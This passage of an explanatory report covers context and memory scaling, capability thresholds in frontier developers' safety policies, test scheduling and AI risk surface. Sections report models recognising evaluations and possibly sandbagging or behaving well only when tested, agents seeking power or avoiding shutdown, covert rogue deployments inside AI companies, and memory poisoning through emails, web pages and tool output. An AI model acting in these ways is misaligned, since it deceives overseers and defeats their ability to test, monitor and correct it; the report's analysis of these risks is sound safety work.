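C is training compute and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The factor w is close to 1 while the prompt fits in the context window and drops towards 0 when it doesn't. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of task. Because the factors multiply, a model too weak to use its prompt gains little from a longer one.

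For arithmetic problems, α is 0.26 and β is 0.56. Ten times the compute of Llama-2-7B raises the first factor from about 0.13 to 0.23, which makes the score 1.7 times as high. The benefit of quadrupling the context depends on how much context the model already had. If the second factor was 0.5, it rises to 0.78 and the score grows by 56 percent, but the score grows by only 5 percent if the factor was already 0.95.

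The researchers fitted the formula to twelve versions of two Llama 2 models, with context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The average error was 1 percentage point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation. When they refitted it using only prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, it predicted scores on longer prompts with errors of 1.7, 6.7 and 0.6 points. It also worked fairly well for most of five other models, but underestimated Gemma-2-2B's common-sense score by 26 points.

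These results are weak evidence about agents. The twelve models' training compute differed by only a factor of two, so the figure for ten times the compute is an extrapolation. The context consisted of up to 511 solved examples of the same kind of problem, and most of the benefit came from the first few. An agent that reads a company's source code needs different information from different files, so its gains from more context might level off much later.

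### Using a long context well

A model can accept a long text without being able to use it. Montgomery and colleagues tested their models on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text. Llama-2-13B with a 128,000-token window scored 82 percent on texts of 4,000 tokens and 16 percent on texts that filled the window. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 45 percent, while the version with a 64,000-token window scored 28 percent. Developers who want a model to work well at a given length should apparently train it on longer texts.

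These models are old, and a short round of extra training extended their context windows, so current models probably lose much less accuracy. Anthropic's warning about context rot suggests that the problem remains, but it includes no figure for how quickly accuracy falls.

More training compute also seems to improve a model's use of context. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) took three versions of a model from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same extra training on long texts. Accuracy at finding several facts in one text rose from 89.5 percent for the earliest version to 97 percent for the latest, but accuracy at answering questions fell from 44 to 40.5 percent.

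They also compared two designs with the same pretraining loss, 1.63. One found the facts 97 percent of the time and the other 84 percent. So pretraining loss, too, can fail to show a large difference in how well base models use long texts.

### Storing knowledge without the arithmetic

Models usually store facts in the same parameters they use for reasoning, so storing more facts also requires more arithmetic per token. A memory layer separates storage from arithmetic by giving the model a large table of trainable entries, of which it reads only a few per token. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), a 12-layer model with one such table outperformed a 24-layer model and ran twice as fast.

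The table needs a fast way to find the right entries. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with about a million entries. Comparing a query with every entry's key would be slow, so the model splits the query in half and compares each half with its own set of 1,024 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each set, identifies one entry, so 2,048 comparisons cover 1,024 × 1,024 entries. The chip then reads the best matches, and memory access takes almost all of the time.

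The Meta researchers added tables of different sizes to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The scores below are for two tests of factual knowledge.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| 4 million entries | 9.8 billion | 14.4 | 51.2 |
| 16 million entries | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
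| 64 million entries | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ten times the training compute | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

With the largest table, the small model performed nearly as well as one that used ten times the compute, but it took about a hundred times as much memory as it did without a table. The last fourfold increase in entries added only 0.6 points on one test and 3.5 on the other. Gains outside factual knowledge were less consistent. Adding a table to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its score on one programming test from 29.9 to 31.7 but lowered it on another from 44.2 to 42.2.

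Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University use a simpler kind of lookup called Engram. The model uses the last two or three tokens to select rows from a table, then weights those rows according to the wider context. Without such a table, a model can need about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person.

The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters and the same arithmetic per token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and the other had fewer experts and a table with 5.7 billion parameters. The table raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 57.4 to 60.4. It raised the score on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard more, from 50.9 to 55.9, perhaps because the early layers no longer had to reconstruct common phrases. The model did best when the table held 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive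 for any given token. It got worse when the table's share was much larger, and the researchers conclude that memory can't replace computation in that range.

When the researchers let the total size grow, loss fell as a power law in the number of table rows over a 39-fold range, with no extra arithmetic. This is the nearest thing to a scaling law for memory, but the gains in ability were small. Making the 5.7-billion-parameter table 3.2 times as large raised MMLU by 0.2 points and BIG-Bench Hard by 1.6, while one programming score fell by 2.4. The researchers think the larger model needed more training to benefit fully.

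An Engram table does not have to take up the chip's high-bandwidth memory. The tokens alone determine which rows the model reads, so the computer can fetch those rows from ordinary memory before the chip needs them. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by less than 3 percent. If frontier developers adopt this design, figures for high-bandwidth memory will understate how much their models can store.

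### Notes between sessions

An agent that works for weeks will produce far more text than a million-token window can hold, so it has to summarise its work, discard parts of it or write notes to files. How useful these notes are depends on whether the agent records the right things, finds them again and notices errors in them.

Notes could make repeated attempts much more effective. Suppose a task has ten possible approaches, only one of which works, and an agent can try one per session. An agent that starts fresh each time and picks at random has a 41 percent chance of succeeding within five sessions and 65 percent within ten. An agent that writes down its failures never repeats one, so its chances are 50 and 100 percent. The advantage is small at first and grows with the number of sessions, so a short test would show little of it. A wrong note could also do lasting damage, for example by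 ruling out the one approach that works.

There is too little evidence on how much real agents gain from notes to support a forecast. Even for context and lookup tables, there is far less evidence than for compute. DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla law to more than 400 models, and the best methods for predicting test scores have worked across a thousandfold increase in compute. The law for context comes from only two base models from 2023, and the power law for Engram comes from one small model tested with tables of different sizes.

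A proper scaling law for memory would require varying memory and compute separately. Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same data and give each the same long projects with different amounts of usable context, say 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens. They would have to hold compute per project constant, because longer contexts also require more compute. In Llama 3.1 70B, comparing a new token with 131,072 earlier ones takes more than twice as many operations as passing it through the parameters.

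To measure the value of notes, the researchers would let some agents keep their notes between sessions, delete the notes of others, and give a third group equally long notes from an unrelated project. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the content of the notes helps. The researchers could then fit a formula to the results from smaller models and shorter contexts and check whether it predicts the results for the largest models and longest contexts.

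### Equal arithmetic, four times the memory

The table compares two eight-chip systems that run Llama 3.1 70B and have the same arithmetic speed, but one has 640 gigabytes of memory and the other has 2,560. A forecast in FLOP would be the same for both. The figures show the most each system could do with full 131,072-token contexts if reading memory were the only limit.

| System | Agents | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second in total |
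|---|---|---|---|
| 640 gigabytes | 11 | 44 | 480 |
| 2,560 gigabytes, same bandwidth | 56 | 11 | 590 |
| 2,560 gigabytes, four times the bandwidth | 56 | 42 | 2,360 |

Quadrupling memory capacity alone lets the system hold five times as many agents, but each runs at a quarter of the speed, so total text output rises by only about 20 percent. This is still useful if most agents are waiting for other programs. If bandwidth also quadruples, total output grows almost fivefold, although both systems can do the same number of operations per second.

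NVIDIA's H100 and H200 offer a milder version of this comparison. They do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 1.4 times as fast. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 achieves up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This gain is larger than bandwidth alone would give, presumably because the larger memory also lets the chip serve more requests at once.

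The two hypothetical systems would get the same score on a short exam question because they run the same model. The larger system could do better on a project that needs more than 131,072 tokens of context, but only with a model trained to use that much context. It could also run a model with a bigger lookup table, which on the evidence so far would mainly improve the model's knowledge of facts.

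More memory also costs more. In SemiAnalysis's test, the B300, which has 50 percent more memory than the B200, could get more throughput from the same model, but the two chips performed about equally well relative to the total cost of owning and running them.

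## Capability thresholds: how they are set and how a crossing is found

A forecast of a model's capabilities changes a developer's plans only if someone has already decided what level calls for action. That threshold can be set in terms of compute, capability or risk, and arguments about AI rules often confuse the three.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A regulator who knows the developer's plans can check it before training starts, but can learn little from it about what the model will do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A capability threshold is much more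 directly related to the danger, but nobody can test whether a model has crossed it until the model exists, and the test can be wrong. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or of its probability, that someone judges unacceptable, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Unlike a limit on compute or capability, it takes account of safeguards, attackers and the number of users. But nobody can measure risk directly, so a developer has to calculate it with a risk model.

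A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose little risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Conversely, publishing a model's parameters may raise the risk a lot even though compute and capability stay the same.

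### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, and then has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

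The argument for compute thresholds assumes that regulators can measure compute, that they can know it in advance, and that capability rises with it. If all three hold, regulators can identify the models most likely to be dangerous before they exist and leave small developers alone. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes much of this and concludes that the thresholds are likely to fail.

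Hooker objects that the rules don't specify how to count FLOP, which leaves loopholes. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it private, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The released model falls below the EU threshold unless the rule also counts the compute used to produce its training data. A clearer definition could close many such loopholes, so the objection is more to how legislators wrote the rules than to using compute as a threshold.

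The second premise holds fairly well for pretraining, which a developer has to plan and pay for. It holds less well after that, because the developer can add more reinforcement learning, other companies can modify the model, and users decide how much inference compute to spend on a task.

Hooker mainly disputes the third premise, noting that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 22 times as many parameters. This comparison overstates the case, because parameter count alone doesn't measure training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. Falcon also came out earlier, so better methods and data could explain Llama's stronger performance. Among models of the same date and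 similar quality of training, compute is still a good guide to capability, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy.

But a fixed threshold can't account for better methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU agreed its threshold in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, well below the threshold. Hooker also points out that none of the policies included a justification for its threshold.

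### How many models the lines will catch

Over time, a growing number of new models exceed a fixed compute threshold, while older capabilities can be reached with less compute than the threshold. In the table, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 90 percent intervals, and Epoch AI's ranges run from a cautious scenario to an aggressive one.

| Threshold | Date | Median number of models | Range | Forecast |
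|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 | Epoch AI |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 | Kumar and Manning |

In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The two forecasts roughly agree, since assuming steady growth between Epoch AI's figures gives nearly 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028. But both draw on the same database, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they're right. The EU could have fewer models to supervise, because the Act doesn't cover those offered only outside the EU, or more, if companies that modify a model count as developers.

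A threshold set relative to the largest run keeps the workload steady, and Hooker similarly recommends one that adjusts automatically each year. But models leave its scope without becoming safer. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, today's largest will be less than a tenth the size of the new largest after about 17 months. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator looking for unknown abilities. For a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as methods improve.

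Hooker also proposes replacing thresholds based on compute alone with a risk index built from several measures of performance. The index would track danger better, but a regulator can't measure performance before training, so the rule would give much less advance notice.

### The gap at inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code, and finds that none of them imposes duties based on inference compute. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs a 10^26 FLOP training run if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 FLOP if it can reason at length and make many attempts. By Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of how inference compute substitutes for training compute, this hundredfold reduction in training would take about 600 times as much inference compute per task, so the gap in the rules mainly helps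 an attacker with a few valuable targets.

Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for a first selection of models but aren't enough on their own. The evidence supports this, since a rough correlation is good enough for deciding which models to test first but much too rough for deciding that an untested model is safe.

### One capability threshold in three wordings

Developers began writing capability thresholds into their own policies in 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the principle as a conditional commitment to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

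The frameworks all recognise the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research, but they set different thresholds for it. Such a speed-up could bring every other dangerous ability before the safeguards against it are ready. The table compares Anthropic's current threshold with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
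|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress is twice as fast, or the company expects it to be, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | Models help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent outperforms human research scientists | A new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
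| Google DeepMind | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | AI has already made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

If AI doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's speed tests can be met only after the acceleration has happened, although OpenAI's researcher agent could provide an earlier signal. Anthropic's threshold also covers expected acceleration.

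Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and its fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

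According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, but nobody knows how large an increase would. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress doubles when researchers work about five times as fast. It interprets Anthropic as requiring a speedup of roughly 40 times, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies around eight. If the 12-fold productivity increase that some Anthropic staff reported to METR were accurate and measured the same thing, Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold by Redwood Research's estimate, but would still be far below the 40-fold requirement.

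### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI research. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's direction rather than a single model.

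The decision followed months of close judgements. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a very low risk through automated research. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version of the same report. Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

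No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, since even METR's later estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When a threshold falls in the middle of such an interval, a crossing can't be proven until well after it happens. Benchmark results also come late, because the research that produced a model is finished by the time anyone tests it. Zinner reports that Anthropic first warned in its filings that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, then later admitted that this had already happened.

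Acting on expectations avoids that delay but makes the decision hard to check. The filing doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. According to Zinner, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

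It is also unclear how much Anthropic must do once a model crosses the threshold. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans from stricter industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Its plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats. A heavily redacted risk report must have an outside review if it covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has not named any existing model that does.

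According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt from the wait as safety research.

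### A shared limit on loss, and a duty to forecast

This objection would apply less to a limit that several developers share. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

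Loss shares some of compute's advantages as a basis for rules. Developers can forecast it from small runs, measure it during training, and stop before they reach a limit. Unlike FLOP, it also reflects better algorithms. However, a limit on loss alone would have missed the large gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3, whose losses are almost identical. A developer could also evade the limit by including less text that resembles the test set in the training data, which would raise the measured loss without making the model much less capable. Nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss, so the limit would be a precaution against unknown dangers, and developers would still need capability tests for specific ones.

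The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025 and has been signed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It requires developers to define tiers of systemic risk, at least partly in terms of capabilities, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other developers. Developers must also give their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

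The Code leaves the method to the developer. It also calls for lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that developers can define by training compute, inference compute, time or other measures. Signatories can therefore take inference compute into account when they plan their tests, although the EU does not count it toward the FLOP threshold it uses to presume that a model is risky.

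### From a test to a verdict

Testers cannot have someone build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use harmless tasks to stand for the dangerous ability. The best first task is one that anyone capable of the dangerous work could also do, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. If a model fails this task despite the tester's best efforts, the tester can rule out the dangerous ability. If it succeeds, the tester learns much less, because making a weapon requires many other skills, so the tester has to try a harder task. As models improve, they pass more of these tasks, which leaves fewer that could rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026) reported this problem in February. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but it had to rely on more subjective judgement than it wanted.

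Next, the tester has to elicit the model's best performance by giving it good tools, a large token budget and several attempts, and by undoing any training that makes it refuse. Fine-tuning on similar tasks can show whether the model has an ability that is hard to elicit with a prompt.

Testers then need to compare the results with what people can do. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred. A tester could give specialists the same tasks, or compare teams with and without the model. The policy's fixed baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compared each model only with the one before it, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single increase looking important.

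Statistical error can also hide a crossing when a test has few tasks. Suppose the threshold is success on half the tasks, and the model solves 8 of 20. Its score of 40 percent is below the threshold, but the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 20 to 60 percent, so the model may well have crossed it. If it solved 80 of 200, the interval would shrink to about 33 to 47 percent, and the tester could conclude that the model was below the threshold on these tasks.

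Even a well-measured model needs a safety margin, because its users will find better ways to use it and the developer will train a successor before the next full test. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. An earlier version had specified a buffer large enough that a model trained with six times the effective compute should still not reach the dangerous level. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. It used rough predictions instead.

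### Tests that read too low

Measurement error can make a score too high or too low, but poor elicitation only makes it too low. Anthropic's 2024 review also found that some of the company's tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It responded in part by extending the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, so that testers had time to do the work properly. More frequent tests catch a crossing sooner, but rushed tests are more likely to miss it.

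Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. In a November 2026 note, METR describes how investigator agents explored 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model with this ability could behave well only when it recognised an alignment test, and so seem safer than it is, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous capability. METR's result shows that models have the knowledge to do either, but not that they use it this way. OpenAI expects models to become still better at recognising tests as loss falls.

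Testers can look for deliberate failure by fine-tuning a model on correct answers and seeing whether its score jumps. They can also use its results on ordinary benchmarks to predict its score on a dangerous task, as Ruan and colleagues did for other abilities, and investigate any model that is strong elsewhere but oddly weak on that task.

### How often to test

The remaining question is how likely a crossing is before the next test. Suppose the hypothetical developer's best model is 10 index points below a threshold. Capability grows by 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5, and the measurement has an error of 2 points. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing within t years is

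P = Φ((g·t − d) / √((s·t)² + m²))

where d is the distance, g the yearly growth, s its standard deviation and m the measurement error. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

In half a year the model should gain 7.5 points, which would leave it 2.5 points short of the threshold. The growth estimate for that period has an uncertainty of 2.5 points, and combining this with the measurement error of 2 points gives √(2.5² + 2²) ≈ 3.2 points. The threshold is therefore 2.5/3.2 ≈ 0.78 standard deviations above the expected result, and the chance of crossing it is about 22 percent.

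Now suppose that growth and its spread both double, to 30 and 10 points a year. A doubling is close to the speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic. The expected gain in half a year is then 15 points, which would end 5 points above the threshold, with a combined uncertainty of 5.4 points. The chance of crossing is about 82 percent.

| Time until the next test | Growth of 15 ± 5 points a year | Growth of 30 ± 10 points a year |
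|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| 3 months | 0.4% | 22% |
| 6 months | 22% | 82% |
| 12 months | 82% | 98% |

A developer whose rate of progress doubles has to test twice as often to keep the same level of protection. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. In the fast case, the chance of a crossing between reports would be 22 percent if they were three months apart and 82 percent if they were six months apart. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring extra analyses when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

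The result is sensitive to bias. If poor elicitation makes the model look 4 points weaker than it is, the true distance to the threshold is 6 points, and the chance of crossing within six months in the slow case rises from 22 to 68 percent. The assumption about how growth varies matters less. The formula treats the growth rate as uncertain but constant between tests. If growth instead fluctuated independently from month to month, the chance would rise from 22 to 27 percent.

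The margin has to cover the time it takes to prepare safeguards as well as the interval between tests. If the developer tests every six months and accepts a 5 percent chance of crossing before the next test, it needs a margin of about 13 points. If new safeguards take another six months to build, the margin has to cover a full year and grows to 24 points. If growth were twice as fast, the margin would be about 47 points, more than the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. At that speed, a developer would do better to build the safeguards before any test shows they are needed.

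Scheduling tests by calendar date also works poorly when compute arrives in large steps. If a fifteenfold increase in effective compute normally comes with 15 points of progress, a 10-point distance to the threshold corresponds to about a sixfold increase, the same as Anthropic's old buffer. The hypothetical developer's tenfold larger run would gain nearly 13 points and probably cross the threshold in one step, even if it finished a week after the last test. The developer should therefore also test whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor, including during training, using saved versions of the model.

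Besides costing more money, very frequent testing produces more false alarms. If a model is 4 points below the threshold, a single test with a 2-point standard error has about a 2 percent chance of placing it above. Twelve independent tests have a 24 percent chance of at least one such false alarm. A sensible developer would run cheap automated tests often and follow up any suspicious result with a thorough test.

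*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors use a similar combination of continuous automated monitoring, reviews after major changes, and periodic deeper assessments. It warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends stating the conditions under which each conclusion expires. For the hypothetical developer, a finding that the model is below the threshold could expire after three months, after a threefold increase in effective compute, or when users get a much larger inference budget than the testers had, whichever comes first.

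## Risk surface: which routes to harm grow with compute and memory

The risk surface is the set of routes by which an AI system could cause or enable harm, with the exposure on each. One route might be wrong medical advice from a chatbot, and its exposure would be the number of medical questions people ask it. If ten times as many people use a model, exposure grows, and the model can become more dangerous even while it stays below every capability threshold.

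Exposure depends on more than capability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also traces routes to harm from a system's affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, connecting a coding model to the controls of a power station opens a new route to harm without changing the model's test scores. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice also tells developers to examine affordances and propensities, such as a tendency to make things up.

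The similar-sounding term "attack surface" comes from computer security. The US standards agency NIST defines it in its glossary as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or extract data. A computer with no outside connections has a very small attack surface, but its owner could still use an AI model on it to plan a crime. The risk surface includes that crime, as well as accidents.

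The risk surface also differs from expected harm, which requires a probability and a severity for every route. Exposure on a route can grow tenfold while expected harm falls, if safeguards improve enough.

### The same model on ten times the hardware

Suppose an operator freezes a model's parameters and gets ten times as many of the same chips. The model scores the same as before on any test with a fixed compute budget. But the operator can now answer ten times as many requests, run ten times as many agents, let each agent work for longer, or cut the price to attract enough customers to use the new chips.

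An operator with ten times the hardware can run ten times as many agents, or twice as many with five times the compute each, and this choice determines which routes to harm grow most. The hypothetical developer has less freedom because its memory grows only fourfold, enough for only about five times as many agents with long contexts.

### Rare behaviour at high volume

If a model does something harmful once in ten million uses, a tester who tries it 10,000 times has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. In a billion uses it will happen about 100 times, and in ten billion about 1,000 times. Even after 10,000 tries without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

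This assumes that the new uses resemble the old ones. Ten times as many accountants will get ten times as many wrong answers about tax, but they may make no more requests for help with a poison. Some harms, such as bias, depend mostly on volume. The EU's Joint Research Centre, which has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach", says that bias can become a risk to society once a model is widely used, even if its capabilities are far from the frontier.

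Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast rare behaviours from small tests. For each test query, they measure the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance is tiny for most queries and much larger for a few. The highest chance one should expect among n queries, Q(n), tends to follow

−log Q(n) = K / n^c

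where K and c come from a fit to the ten test queries with the highest chances. Krajewski and colleagues' law for test scores has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries. In the example below, a tester has measured the first two rows and uses the formula for the rest.

| Number of queries | Highest chance expected among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
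| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries, they predicted the highest chance among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give a developer false confidence.

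In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model many job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when the model had not preferred the bad option in any test, which is when a forecast matters most.

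The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range too, but they did not test this because simulating a billion queries was too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails, which would probably make the forecasts too low.

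### More copies, and less time to respond

Copies of one model share its mistakes. Suppose 100 hospitals use different systems, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. On a typical day, about one hospital has a failure, and the others can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model and the same input makes it fail, the average number of failures is unchanged, but they all happen on the same day. *SoK* (2026), which reviews the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, treats the spread of failures through shared models and an organisation's capacity to respond as two separate dimensions of risk.

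Extra chips speed up only the work that agents can divide among themselves. A break-in with 32 steps that must be done in order takes about as long as before. But suppose attackers want to search 10,000 systems for a weakness, at an hour each, and defenders take 24 hours to respond. A hundred agents can search 2,400 systems in that time, while a thousand can search all 10,000 in ten hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "flash attacks" for attacks that succeed before any human defender can react.

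A developer's own agents can also cause harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. If staff can review 1,000 of the 100,000 agent sessions run each day, they see 1 percent. If ten times the hardware runs ten times as many sessions, the same staff see 0.1 percent. The developer could use some of the new chips to run automated monitors, but would then have fewer for other work.

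### Agents that work for longer and remember

An agent that runs for longer can do more, as AISI's hacking tests showed, but it also reads more text that might mislead it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists stored memory entries, emails, web pages and tool output among the inputs an attacker can use to influence an AI system. An agent's notes therefore add to its attack surface as well as to the risk surface.

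Memory can turn a brief problem into a lasting one. Suppose that in 1 percent of sessions an agent reads something false or hostile that distorts its work. Without notes, the damage is limited to those sessions. If the agent saves what it read and trusts it from then on, its notes have a 63 percent chance of being corrupted by the hundredth session, and on average 37 of the first 100 sessions are affected. Deleting the notes every ten sessions would reduce that average to about 5, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned.

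This route barely depends on hardware. A developer could widen it a great deal just by switching on a memory feature.

### Falling prices and the spread of abilities

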